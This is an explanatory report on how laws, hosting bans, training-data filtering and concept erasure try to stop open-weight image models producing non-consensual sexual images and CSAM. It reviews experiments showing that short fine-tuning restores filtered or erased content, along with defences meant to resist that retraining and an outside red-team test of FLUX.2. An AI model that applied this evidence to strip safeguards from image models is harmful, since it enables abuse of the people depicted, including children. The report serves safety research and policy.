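The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required websites that host user content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. A LoRA file is not an image, so the Act does not obviously require a site to delete one. Civitai cited the Act when it banned models of real people, but the ban went well beyond what the Act required.

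Arkansas went further the same year with Act 827, a law on sexual deepfakes that covers developers of the technology as well as people who make the pictures. But a state has little practical power over an anonymous hobbyist or a company abroad.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a LoRA trained for that purpose, and because possession alone is enough, moving the file to another site is no defence. It does not obviously cover a general-purpose base model that can also produce CSAM. Hosts also have duties under the UK's Online Safety Act, and in July 2025 Civitai began blocking UK visitors rather than comply.

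The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring safeguards. By June 2027, member states must criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, under a 2024 directive. An amendment to the EU's AI Act would also ban AI systems that are designed to create such images or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, and the ban is due to apply from 2 December if member states' governments formally adopt it in the Council.

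The clause on safeguards matters most for open-weight models, because a developer or host could break it without intending any abuse. But it is unclear what counts as a reasonable safeguard for a model that users can easily retrain. If a safety checker is enough, developers can comply by including one that users can delete in moments. Few open-weight image models would qualify if the safeguard has to survive fine-tuning. It is also unclear who must provide the safeguard when one company develops a model, a hobbyist builds a Space around it and Hugging Face runs the Space. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that a ban on undressing apps could miss tools that are not apps. Regulators have not had time to settle these questions.

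### Fewer downloads, or the same downloads elsewhere?

Nobody has published the most direct evidence, which would be the total downloads of the same models across all sites before and after May 2025. Existing figures count models rather than downloads, or cover one site at one time.

From November 2022 to December 2024, people downloaded Civitai's celebrity models about 570,000 times a month on average. Hugging Face's models of real people were getting about 78,000 downloads a month at the end of that period. On this rough comparison, Hugging Face's downloads would have had to rise about eightfold to make up for all of Civitai's. That is possible, but the disguised file names would have made it difficult.

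The share of models that reappeared may differ greatly from the share of downloads they accounted for. The 5,000 copies could have met most of the demand if the archivers saved the most popular models first, but would have met much less if they saved whatever they came across. The ban also did not affect the 15 million downloads that had already taken place.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would "at least temporarily" hamper people making NCII, which seems about right. Before the ban, a visitor could come across a model of an actress while browsing and use it minutes later. Afterwards, a visitor had to know that an index existed, follow it to a disguised file and usually run the model on their own hardware. Many casual users probably gave up, but committed users still had the archive, and anyone could still train a replacement LoRA.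 Kamachee and colleagues argue that this sort of friction reduces harm even when it doesn't stop determined people, and the ban is consistent with that, although no download figures confirm it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a clearer case of displacement. Hosting rules seem to work better against thousands of obscure files that people find through a search page than against one well-known file that any host may legally carry.

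Newer models are also making the files that Civitai deleted matter less, because an editing model, like an image-to-video model, needs only a photograph of the person, not a LoRA. Civitai's deleted models were mostly of celebrities and internet personalities, but only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded involved someone recognisable. Some of the other pictures may have been AI-generated. If the rest showed ordinary people, few of those people would have had a model on Civitai to remove.

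## Experiments with filtered training data

Controlled experiments show better than public releases how hard it is to undo the filtering of a model's training data by retraining the model. In the most direct experiment, Creţu and colleagues trained matched models with and without pictures of children, then tried to get the filtered models to produce the forbidden content.

Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this advice. Creţu and colleagues found no earlier test of whether this would prevent CSAM. They filtered out pictures of children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

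### A security game

Creţu and colleagues define security as a game, an idea they borrow from cryptography. An adversary plays against the developer of a model:

1. The adversary may change the model, for example by fine-tuning it. A user of a company's website usually has to skip this step.
2. The adversary picks a prompt and some starting noise.
3. The model generates a picture.
4. A judge labels the picture, and the adversary wins if the label matches what they wanted.

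Besides forbidden content, an adversary might want a photorealistic picture or one that resembles a particular person, so a model can be secure against one of these goals but not another.

Nobody can prove that every adversary will fail, because nobody can try every prompt, noise pattern and change to the model. Creţu and colleagues therefore count how many pictures a given adversary has to generate. If each picture has a chance r of success, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is again 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The adversary needs the smallest n for which this chance is at least α, here 95%. If r is 23%, the adversary needs twelve pictures, which give a 95.7% chance, because eleven give only 94.4%.

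A defence could in principle make r tiny. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of how long a developer might want an attack to take. At ten seconds per picture, that is about 63 million pictures, which requires an r of about one in 21 million. But anyone with the weights can raise r by fine-tuning, so Creţu and colleagues aim to make adapting an open-weight model cost about as much as training one from scratch. If adapting it costs less, the published model saves the adversary some work. A filter can't usefully push the cost any higher, because the adversary could then train a new model instead.

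### Finding the pictures to remove

Creţu and colleagues first tested more than 20 methods of detecting children in captioned pictures, based on the picture, the caption or both. On 10,000 pictures of people, the best method found 93.9% of those that included a child. It combined LLaVA, an open-weight model that answers questions about pictures, with a search of the captions for 556 words and phrases.

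This method also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were false positives. One reason is that it matched keywords inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". LLaVA alone wrongly flagged only 10.9% of the pictures without children, but it also caught fewer of the pictures with children (87.9%).

They used the combined method to filter two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million. It performed worse on the larger dataset, where it found 87.3% of the children in a test sample. A commercial face-analysis service paired with a language model would have found 92.4%, but labelling the whole dataset that way would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days. The combined method took nine days on eight GPUs.

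The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. It left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset (0.6% of what remained) and 519,000 in the larger one (2.1%). In a dataset of billions of pictures, like the ones used to train commercial models, the filter would miss millions.

### Children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues chose images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM because glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks. The filtered models could still learn about glasses from pictures of adults.

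The researchers wrote 900 prompts and also used a language model to improve prompts automatically. More than 1,100 people recruited online then judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures needed from the filtered model, written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Pictures needed from the filtered model, improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
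| Extra pictures needed after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Twelve pictures take a minute or two to generate, so the filter was a weak defence even against someone who could only write prompts. But it did more than the number of attempts suggests. Any picture of a person who looked under 18 counted as a success, and many of the filtered models' successes showed teenagers. These models had apparently learned to draw adults and could adapt that to somewhat younger people, but they had much more trouble with young children.

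Fine-tuning removed most of this remaining protection in 16 minutes. Creţu and colleagues used 1,000 pictures of children, not selected for glasses, and the models could then generate children wearing glasses. Training each model from scratch had taken 480 GPU-hours (four GPUs for five days), so fine-tuning took about 1/1,800 as much processor time, though on a different type of processor. After statistical adjustment, the people in the images still appeared about three years older than those generated by the unfiltered models.

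Personalisation worked as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. Creţu and colleagues tested it with three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, and members of their team judged the results. They found no significant difference in how often the pictures showed glasses or resembled the right child. They had ten pictures per child from each model, so they could have missed a small difference.

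The filter also affected pictures it wasn't meant to prevent. The filtered model trained on the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, became much worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most people photographed in playgrounds are children. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew women who looked about 9 to 13 years older. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others. A standard measure of overall picture quality hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would probably not have noticed these problems.

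### Restoring something the model had never seen

The fine-tuned models had still seen some children in their original training, so a perfect filter might have withstood fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon from a game released in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's training data had therefore, in effect, been perfectly filtered for Sprigatito. Before fine-tuning, the model failed to draw it from its name or from 20 written descriptions, each tried five times. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

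The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped. When Creţu and colleagues replaced the name with a scrambled version, the model learned the character but couldn't reliably add glasses until they also fine-tuned the text encoder. It then succeeded 85 times out of 100.

*Opt-In Art* (2024) reports a similar result for a whole category of pictures. The researchers trained a model on photographs, with no paintings or drawings, and then used a LoRA to teach it an artist's style from a few examples. In user studies and automatic tests, its pictures matched those of models trained on huge amounts of art. The researchers presented this as good news because artists could decide whether to contribute their work. But filtering all art out of the training data gives an artist little protection if someone else fine-tunes the model on their pictures.

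Sprigatito and painting styles are probably easy to learn. Stable Diffusion could already generate cats, cartoons and presumably other Pokémon, and a style consists largely of colours and textures that also appear in photographs. These results show that a perfect filter doesn't make relearning impossible. But sexual content involves whole bodies, contact between people and unfamiliar poses, so 200 pictures is not a good estimate of what explicit content would require.

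### GLIDE, a model trained without people

Fine-tuning had already undone a much broader filter before the first Stable Diffusion came out. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) described an OpenAI image model with 3.5 billion parameters. They thought releasing it without safeguards would make convincing deepfakes much easier to produce, so OpenAI published only a 300-million-parameter model trained on pictures without people. They had also removed many violent pictures and two hate symbols from its training data.

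Nichol and colleagues tuned their detector to miss fewer than 1% of the people, and it missed none in a separate batch of 1,024 pictures. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 0.3%, which would leave 300,000 pictures of people in every 100 million, and they had started with several hundred million. Even so, they never got the finished model to draw a recognisable person, though they tried hard.

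That is a much better result than Creţu and colleagues', whose models produced a child wearing glasses within 12 attempts. Their models had been trained on many images of adults and only had to make them younger, whereas GLIDE had been trained on almost nothing similar. The public model's small size may also have helped, since small models are worse at combining things. But few people would want a general-purpose image model that can't draw people, and the public model was also worse than an unfiltered model of the same size at drawing simple symbols such as the recycling logo. Nichol and colleagues thought this was probably because the filter had left less training data.

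The GLIDE paper also tested the filtered model with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data. CLIP scored how well each unfinished image matched the prompt, and the score guided the next step. Together, the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions. Another public image model did about as well or better with the same CLIP, so the filtered model gave potential abusers little they didn't already have.

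Less than two months after the release, a volunteer, Mullis, had fine-tuned the model on a million captioned pictures, using each twice (*LAIONIDE*, 2022). This was less than a third of the training that went into Waifu Diffusion 1.3. A week later, Mullis had trained it further with computing time from Stability AI. LAION trained a third version on about 2.5 million pictures and demonstrated it with a prompt for people walking in the rain with umbrellas. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) also shows the two models' pictures side by side, including some of a group of people in a street.

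These few examples don't show how well the retrained models drew people in general. Some of the models' pictures also had watermarks copied from the new training data. The makers of the second version had removed pictures that the dataset's labels marked as explicit or probably explicit, which they described as "better than nothing". They evidently wanted a more useful model, and they undid OpenAI's filter but added a weaker one of their own.

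Restoring the ability to depict people took a thousand times as many pictures as Creţu and colleagues used for children. Neither group looked for the smallest number that would work, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that filtering out a broader category is harder to undo because the model retains less related content.

### How much unsafe data matters

Most developers are unlikely to remove every person or every child from their training data, and Stability AI's looser filter for version 2.1 let some explicit pictures back in. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of partial filtering by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets that differed in size and in the proportion of unsafe pictures, which included violence, weapons and self-harm as well as sexual content. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model,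 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe results, and assessed the pictures with automatic classifiers.

They also fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, none of which any of their four classifiers considered unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% (as collected) | 20.6% | 26.6% |
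| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Removing every flagged picture from the original dataset lowered unsafe outputs by about a fifth. Most of the harm from unsafe pictures came from the first few per cent, so cutting their share of the data from 10% to 5% has almost no effect. On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of each model's pictures as unsafe, which is roughly its error rate.

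The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. Training on the smaller dataset also repeated each of those pictures more often, so Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training another model for twice as long without changing its data. Its share of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

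Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would work even less well for large commercial models, because more pictures of children would slip through. But if the proportion of these pictures matters rather than the number, a larger dataset with an equally accurate filter should be no worse. The forbidden combination was easier to produce with their larger dataset, but its filter was also less accurate and left in more than three times the proportion of children. Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their model and found almost no change. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would work better or worse at commercial scale than it did in Creţu and colleagues' small models.

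A model trained on no flagged pictures still produced many unsafe ones. The filter had missed some unsafe pictures, but when Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. In the first version of their paper, dated 27 May 2026, they blamed the text encoder, which had learned from unfiltered text. An encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, but when they removed the encoder's signal for unsafe content in a later test, the rate did not fall. They now think the image generator itself combines harmless things into unsafe pictures.

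Nudity was one of the categories most sensitive to the training data, but filtering fell far short of eliminating it. In a sample of 4,000 prompts, presumably including about 400 for nudity, the model trained on no flagged pictures gave unsafe results for 154 of the nudity prompts. Similarly, the forum user found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced the occasional nude.

The results that matter most for durability came after fine-tuning, which reduced the benefit of filtering the original dataset from 4 percentage points to 1.3, although nobody was trying to undo the filtering. A much shorter round of fine-tuning had nearly the same effect on the fully filtered model. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing whatever a prompt described, including unsafe things. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model for better portraits may therefore weaken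 the effect of filtering without knowing it. The researchers did not fine-tune any model on unsafe pictures, so they did not measure how quickly someone could deliberately restore a model's ability to produce them.

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. But their measures average over many subjects, and the older mothers in Creţu and colleagues' pictures had not shown up in a similar average. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, and most of the training pictures were AI-generated, many by Flux. When the team trained on real photographs instead, a model trained on no flagged pictures still produced unsafe outputs 23.1% of the time, so the choice of pictures can matter as much as the filter.

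### The determined adversary and the average user

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". On Civitai, however, people made 199 times as many explicit models from the unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1 as from the filtered version 2. Both findings can be true, because the experiment measured what a capable person can do in an afternoon, while the Civitai figures reflect what many people chose to do.

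Suppose 10,000 people want something that a filtered model can't draw, and 1% of them are willing to retrain the model. The filter stops the other 9,900 unless one of those 100 people uploads a good retrained model where the rest can find it, in which case the filter stops almost nobody.

For CSAM, Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should plan for determined adversaries. People who make CSAM are already breaking the law, may pool their money and skills, and may be willing to wait days for an image. A single offender with a retrained model can do serious harm without sharing the model. However, major hosting sites ban such models, so casual offenders may have more trouble finding one.

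Most users who want adult pornography are less determined, but they also need less determination because hosting sites openly carry models for it. Filtering is probably most effective against people who would make a sexual image of a classmate or colleague on impulse if the tool were at hand, but would not spend an evening learning to retrain a model. None of these experiments studied such people. The adversaries were researchers who knew how to fine-tune a model and had the data and hardware ready.

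Neither Creţu and colleagues nor Friedrich and colleagues tested the most relevant case, a model trained without explicit pictures and then fine-tuned on legal pornography of adults. That test would avoid the legal problem of working with CSAM and show directly how much data and time it takes to undo the kind of filter that Stability AI used. Until someone publishes it, the estimate for explicit content has to come from easier concepts such as Sprigatito and from projects such as Chroma, whose makers were also trying to improve many other things.

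## Experiments with content removed after training

Concept erasure takes far less compute than retraining a model on filtered data. In most laboratory tests, however, a short round of fine-tuning restored some of the erased content, sometimes even when the fine-tuning images were unrelated to it.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which later studies use as a standard comparison. To remove a concept, ESD needs its name but no images. It fine-tunes one copy of the original model using targets computed from a second, frozen copy.

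The original model can estimate the noise in an unfinished picture with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two estimates is the prompt's effect. Image generators normally exaggerate that difference so that pictures match their prompts more closely. ESD trains the second copy to reverse it for the erased concept:

ε_new(z, c) ← ε_old(z) − η [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z)]

Here z is the unfinished latent, c is the concept's name, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right. Suppose the old model's estimate for one number in the latent is 0.50 without a prompt and 0.62 with the concept's name. At η = 1 the new model's target is 0.38, so the name now lowers the estimate by 0.12, as much as it used to raise it, and this moves the picture away from the concept.

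Gandikota and colleagues derive this target from a rule about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

A picture x becomes less likely the more strongly the old model associates it with the concept. At η = 1, if the old model gives one picture a 90% probability of matching the concept and another a 1% probability, the first becomes 90 times rarer relative to the second.

The training took 1,000 updates, each on one unfinished picture the model had generated. Gandikota and colleagues report that ESD suppressed explicit images about as well as Stability AI's strict data filter. That filter was less effective than users' complaints suggest. On 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's. The change of text encoder may account for some of the drop,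 and pictures with exposed body parts are often not pornographic.

The paper also claimed that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This holds for a user who only edits the surrounding code, which is enough to defeat a safety checker, but not for one who trains the weights again.

### Avoiding a concept without losing it

ESD's formula sets a target for what the model does when given the concept's name, but it doesn't require the model to lose the ability to draw the concept. One version, ESD-x, retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and leaves the layers that do most of the drawing unchanged. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues recommend another version, ESD-u, which retrains everything except cross-attention, because nudity can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

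Lu and colleagues distinguish between making a model avoid a concept and destroying the concept within it. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. In one test, the original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture. A model erased with ESD-x produced the erased concept in 38% of these pictures, compared with under 4% when given an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 55% when the original model did the first ten steps.

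The original model's head start partly explains the result, since it supplies the rough layout. But a cruder method, which simply trains the model to get worse at the concept, produced the concept in only 1% of pictures after five steps and 3% after ten. The ESD-x model could evidently still complete the picture. However, the cruder method did more damage to unrelated objects and styles, which a classifier recognised in 52% of its pictures, compared with 71% for ESD-x.

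No single test was enough to show whether a concept had been erased. One erasure method withstood several tests, but a model treated with it could still fill in a missing piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Specially chosen inputs can also bring back erased concepts without retraining, and erasure methods vary greatly in how well they resist this.

### Content that came back by accident

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, studied how fine-tuning for an innocent reason affects a model that has had content erased. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities.

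The table shows how often four of the methods still produced the erased content before and after this fine-tuning. "Unsafe content" means hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, not nudity.

| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
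| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD and EraseDiff, which both erase by fine-tuning, lost most of their effect. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) kept the most of its effect. It calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that a celebrity's name has roughly the same effect as "a person". MACE combines a similar calculation with fine-tuning, and its results were in between.

UCE's stability on unsafe content is little evidence of durability, because UCE had removed hardly any of that content in the first place. The test used benchmark prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, and UCE reduced this only to 65%. UCE redirects particular words, which works well for a celebrity's name but poorly for violence, because no particular word controls it.

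Erased content can also return quickly. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities, MACE began to fail after 20 steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that models sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in place of an aeroplane. They call this even more concerning, but it happened on fewer than 1% of prompts for every method.

To explain the results, they analysed a much simpler model, which estimates noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix. Erasure removes the part of the matrix that deals with the concept. Fine-tuning then pushes the matrix in various directions, and any push that overlaps with the concept's directions restores some of what erasure removed. They calculate a minimum size for that push:

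push towards the concept ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

Here 1 − α is the proportion of noise in the picture, and γ measures the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the fine-tuning pictures vary little in the concept's directions, even a small push can change the matrix a lot, because little in the training counteracts it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that in this simple model, any overlap between the fine-tuning and the erased concept makes some return inevitable, but their formula doesn't quite support that. They define γ as the smallest overlap across all fine-tuning directions, so if even one direction doesn't overlap with the erased concept, γ is zero and the guarantee disappears. The analysis shows how erased content could return, but the experiments are much better evidence that it does.

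*The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) found the same problem with nudity. It took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one concept erased and fine-tuned them on ten other concepts in turn, using 50 pictures of each. In the main object test, the erased concept was golf balls, and the other concepts ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. A classifier screened the training pictures to make sure none contained the erased concept.

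| Erasure method | Nudity before fine-tuning | After four concepts | After all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 24% | 76% | 73% |
| MACE | 16% | 68% | 70% |
| Receler | 0% | 53% | 61% |

The unmodified model scored 95%. Training on 200 pictures covering four concepts, with each picture used eight times for a total of 1,600 examples, was enough to undo most of the erasure. The test used only 20 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be chance.

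*The Illusion of Unlearning* nevertheless lists MACE and Receler as resistant to the return of nudity. It counts nudity as having returned only if the pictures also match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did, and the pictures from these two models didn't. The models may therefore have regained nudity while remaining bad at following instructions. Such a model would frustrate someone who wants a particular explicit picture, but it would still be unsafe to use in a children's drawing app.

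These results matter for ordinary users of open-weight models, most of whom fine-tune for harmless reasons. Friedrich and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning also weakens the effect of data filtering, but the share of unsafe pictures typically rose by a few percentage points in their study, while it often rose by 30 to 50 points in these experiments. The studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

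### Training a model to resist retraining

Several groups have tried to make erasure last by preparing the model for an attack. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, repeatedly simulate a few steps of malicious fine-tuning while they erase a concept, then adjust the model so that those steps work badly. To a first approximation, they minimise

−L_bad + τ ‖∇L_bad‖² + τζ (∇L_bad · ∇L_good)

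L_bad is the model's error on explicit pictures, and L_good is its error on related harmless ones. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which an error changes fastest. τ is the size of a fine-tuning step, and ζ is a weight the developer chooses. The first term keeps the error on explicit pictures high. The second makes that error respond slowly to fine-tuning. The third pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning that improves explicit pictures then worsens related harmless ones, such as ordinary pictures of women, an effect Gao and colleagues call self-destruction.

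They tested the idea on six erasure methods by fine-tuning on explicit pictures for up to 300 steps. They generated those pictures with FLUX.1, so an attacker could do the same without collecting photographs. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that showed nudity after 300 steps of fine-tuning on pictures made from a single prompt. The unmodified model scored 97%.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After, without the extra protection | After, with it |
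|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6% | 54% | 38% |
| SDD | 1% | 54% | 35% |
| UCE | 17% | 58% | 43% |
| RECE | 5% | 23% | 15% |

The protection slowed the return of nudity but didn't stop it. With ESD-u, the protected model reached 38% after 300 steps, while the unprotected one was at 25% after 100 steps and 45% after 200. The protected model therefore took between 100 and 200 steps longer to reach the same level. The choice of erasure method made more difference. RECE, which repeats UCE's calculation to catch what earlier rounds missed, did better without the extra protection than the other three methods did with it.

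One kind of test can give a misleading picture of UCE. Its results hardly changed when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on other celebrities, but 300 steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures more than tripled its nudity score.

Self-destruction also seems to fade. After one step of malicious fine-tuning, a protected model prompted for an image of a woman produced something with no human features. Over the next eleven steps it regained some ability to draw women, though the quality was still fairly low. This is expected, since the formula describes the model at the start of an attack and becomes less accurate with each further step.

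The protection worked better against accidental reversal of the removal. After 300 training steps on harmless pictures, nudity had risen to 15% with ordinary ESD-u but only 4% with the protected version.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, try to remove more of what the model knows. A model can produce pure noise when asked for something explicit while its inner layers still carry the relevant information. They express this with a standard result from information theory:

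information in the inner layers ≥ information in the output

Suppressing a model's output does not guarantee that the content is gone from the layers behind it. GIFT trains the model to do badly on unwanted pictures and to replace its inner responses to them with random noise. It alternates this with training on safe pictures to limit the damage.

IMMA, an earlier method and GIFT's main rival, blocks retraining by making the model bad at learning almost anything. Abdalla and colleagues designed GIFT so that people could still adapt the model for harmless purposes. They used 20 pictures to protect Stable Diffusion 1.5 against explicit content, then attacked it by training it on another 20 from the same collection. A model treated with ESD quickly relearned explicit content under this attack. The GIFT model still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps, though it could learn a safe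 subject. Another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt improved both results, but the researchers leave the explanation to future work.

The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, with no success rates. Abdalla and colleagues measured art styles more carefully, and there the protection wore off sooner. An ESD model recovered Van Gogh's style by step 100. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. The model then began to reproduce the training pictures, but it still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. They also showed that GIFT resists LoRA, although they had not prepared it for any particular fine-tuning method. Each protected model covered only one concept, whereas a developer would want to block many at once.

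In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced ResAlign, which estimates the model that a full fine-tuning run would produce instead of simulating the run's first few steps. It also prepares the model for a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods. They found that ResAlign kept models safer after fine-tuning than earlier erasure methods did.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a geometric method instead of simulation. The method records the directions that the model's layers use for content the developer wants to keep, then strengthens the erasure using only changes at right angles to them. Fine-tuning on ordinary content should then move the weights along the recorded directions without undoing the erasure. The method takes about 6 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while meta-unlearning takes about 2 hours on much more expensive hardware.

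The paper describes the result as a guarantee that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". That is plausible if people fine-tune on the kind of content the method recorded. Fine-tuning on explicit pictures would presumably move the weights in other directions, including those the erasure used, so the guarantee looks much weaker against someone trying to undo the erasure.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also objects that self-destruction responds the same way to malicious and legitimate fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues report the opposite. Their protected models still made good pictures after 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data. However, they tried only one harmless dataset, and an artist's fine-tuning on life drawings might still damage the model.

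### What 2,500 steps cost

The longest attack in these experiments, in GIFT, ran for 2,500 steps, which is very few by hobbyists' standards. If each step used one picture, the attack used 2,500 training examples, while the anime model Waifu Diffusion 1.3 used about 2,700 times as many. At Waifu Diffusion's cost per example, the attack would have cost a little over a dollar.

| Training run | Different pictures | Training examples |
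|---|---|---|
| Attack on GIFT, explicit content | 20 | 2,500 at one picture per step |
| Harmless fine-tuning that revived nudity in *The Illusion of Unlearning* | 200 | 1,600 |
| Waifu Diffusion 1.3 | 680,000 | 6.8 million |
| Stability AI's retraining for version 2.1 | not published | about 450 million |

The number of different pictures may matter more than the number of steps. With 20 pictures and 2,500 steps, the model would train on each picture 125 times, which encourages memorisation. That is roughly what happened with Van Gogh, when the GIFT model copied its training pictures without learning the style. Several thousand varied pictures might have taught it the style, and people who retrain models usually have far more than that.

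A defense that costs about a dollar to defeat could still stop some people. Someone who downloads a popular LoRA recipe, runs it for an hour and gets noise may well give up, and hosting sites would carry fewer working add-ons if most first attempts failed. But the groups that retrained whole models spent thousands of dollars, or hundreds of thousands in Chroma's case, and none of these experiments tested retraining at anything near that scale.

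The models in these experiments are also old, and anyone can still download the unprotected originals. This kind of resistance would matter only if a developer built it into a new and better model before releasing it.

### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs has gone further in this direction than most developers of open-weight image models, and it has published some results. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe*, dated 24 February 2026, describes the safeguards in FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1. The company filtered nude and pornographic images and known CSAM out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models over several rounds to suppress NCII and CSAM, whether a user enters a text prompt or uploads a photograph to alter.

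Before releasing five FLUX.2 models, the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack them. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with photographs attached. The prompts ranged from direct requests to attempts to assemble a forbidden picture from innocent parts. Human reviewers judged the results. Cinder ran the same tests on rival open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

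Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as rival models, and that fine-tuning after the main training removed 77 to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions. The company paid for the tests and published only relative rates, with Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 performing worst. Without absolute rates, nobody can tell how many attempts a patient user would need. If 1% of attempts succeeded, for example, about 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone running the model at home can make that many in an evening.

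Even so, this is a much better test than most developers have published, and it gives a rough idea of how much data filtering and suppression after training each contributed. The earlier versions had presumably already benefited from filtered data, yet they had between 4 and 50 times as many vulnerabilities as the finished models. Most of the measured safety therefore came from suppression after training, the kind that fine-tuning has undone in the laboratory. A user who reversed all of that suppression could erase much of the tenfold advantage over rival models, leaving only what the filter provides.

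Black Forest Labs acknowledges this gap, saying its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or LoRAs. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models and to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker needs. This is a prediction, though it may be right, since an attacker has to overcome the data filter as well as the suppression. Gao and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat on FLUX.2, and the company is well placed to do it before its next release.

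Other safeguards depend on users' cooperation. The licence for the largest model, FLUX.2 [dev], requires anyone who runs it to use content filters or review images by hand, and the company says it may check known deployers at random. Users must accept these terms before downloading the model from its official Hugging Face page. They can download the unmodified weights without that step from Unsloth's copy on the same site, *FLUX.2-dev*, though the terms still apply.

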